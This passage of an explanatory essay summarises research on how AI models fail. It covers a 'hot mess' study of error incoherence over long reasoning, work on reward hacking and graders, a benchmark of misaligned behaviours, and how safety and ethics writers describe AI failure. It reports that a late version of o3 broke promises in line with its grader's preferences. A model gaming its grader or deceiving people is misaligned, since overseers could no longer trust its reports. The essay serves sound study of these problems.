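error = bias² + variance

"Bias" here means a consistent error in one direction, not discrimination. Variance is how much a model's answers differ between attempts. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error due to variance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

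Suppose the right answer is 0. A machine that always answers 10 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A machine that answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half also has an error of 100, but its average answer is right, so the error all comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. A machine that alternates between 14 and 2 has an average answer of 8, so bias contributes 64 to its error and variance 36, for an incoherence of 0.36. Hägele and colleagues used a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

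The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent.

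Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a simplified experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a goal. As model size increased, the models' ability to pursue the right goal improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

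"The Hot Mess of AI" concluded that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently. If that is right, the indifference claim is weaker, because it usually assumes a machine that can pursue its goal through a long series of actions.

The study's tasks can't settle this, however. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a science question on every attempt is consistent, but it isn't pursuing a goal. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed these answers matched what people wanted. They worry that consistent error will come to dominate as models improve if the stated objective is wrong. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Højmark and colleagues, who tested what happens when the grader and the developers want different things. Hägele and colleagues thought their findings made research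 on reward hacking relatively more important.

Their models were also well behind those of late 2026. A 17-million-line proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that long projects must end in incoherence. Lean may be part of the explanation, since its automatic checking lets a model find and discard its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues expected such error correction to reduce incoherence, but pointed out that many real-world actions can't be undone.

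The indifference claim has held up better than the incapacity claim, at least as an account of motive. The late version of o3 broke promises in a pattern that followed the grader's preferences, with no sign of hostility. It is still unknown whether a model would follow such a preference through months of independent work, against people trying to stop it.

### How has each community changed its language?

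By 2014, AI safety advocates were assuring the public that AI would probably not be malicious. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues defined the misalignment they were measuring partly as "showing malicious intent to harm or control humans", and gave "being generally evil" as an intuitive description of the change in the model's behavior. They used these words to classify answers, not to attribute feelings to a machine, but earlier safety writers had tried to keep such words out of the discussion.

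In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues went in the other direction with the terms "industrial accidents" and "hot mess", which suggest unreliable machinery and are closer to how Raji and colleagues wrote about AI products in 2022. In July, Højmark and colleagues defined reward-seeking by how a model's behavior changes when it learns something new about its grader, so they did not have to decide whether reward is the model's only goal.

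In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a benchmark that replaces one general misalignment score with scores for eight behaviors. These behaviors include deception and hostility to humans, but also discrimination, a central concern of AI ethics. Researchers in both fields could use the results, although the benchmark measures how fine-tuning changes a model and doesn't examine who suffers from the discrimination.

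These papers had different purposes and are too few to establish a trend across AI safety. They do show that safety researchers now describe AI failures in several ways, some of which sound more like malice and others more like malfunction.

AI ethics shows less sign of change. The clearest sign is Arvind Narayanan's move from "snake oil" to "normal technology" in 2025, since the newer term allows for AI being very capable. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were still using the older language in 2026.

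Some critics have had no reason to revise their language, because their arguments never depended on AI being weak. For instance, Silva and Oduro's 2026 complaint about racial harm would apply equally to a model that proves famous theorems.
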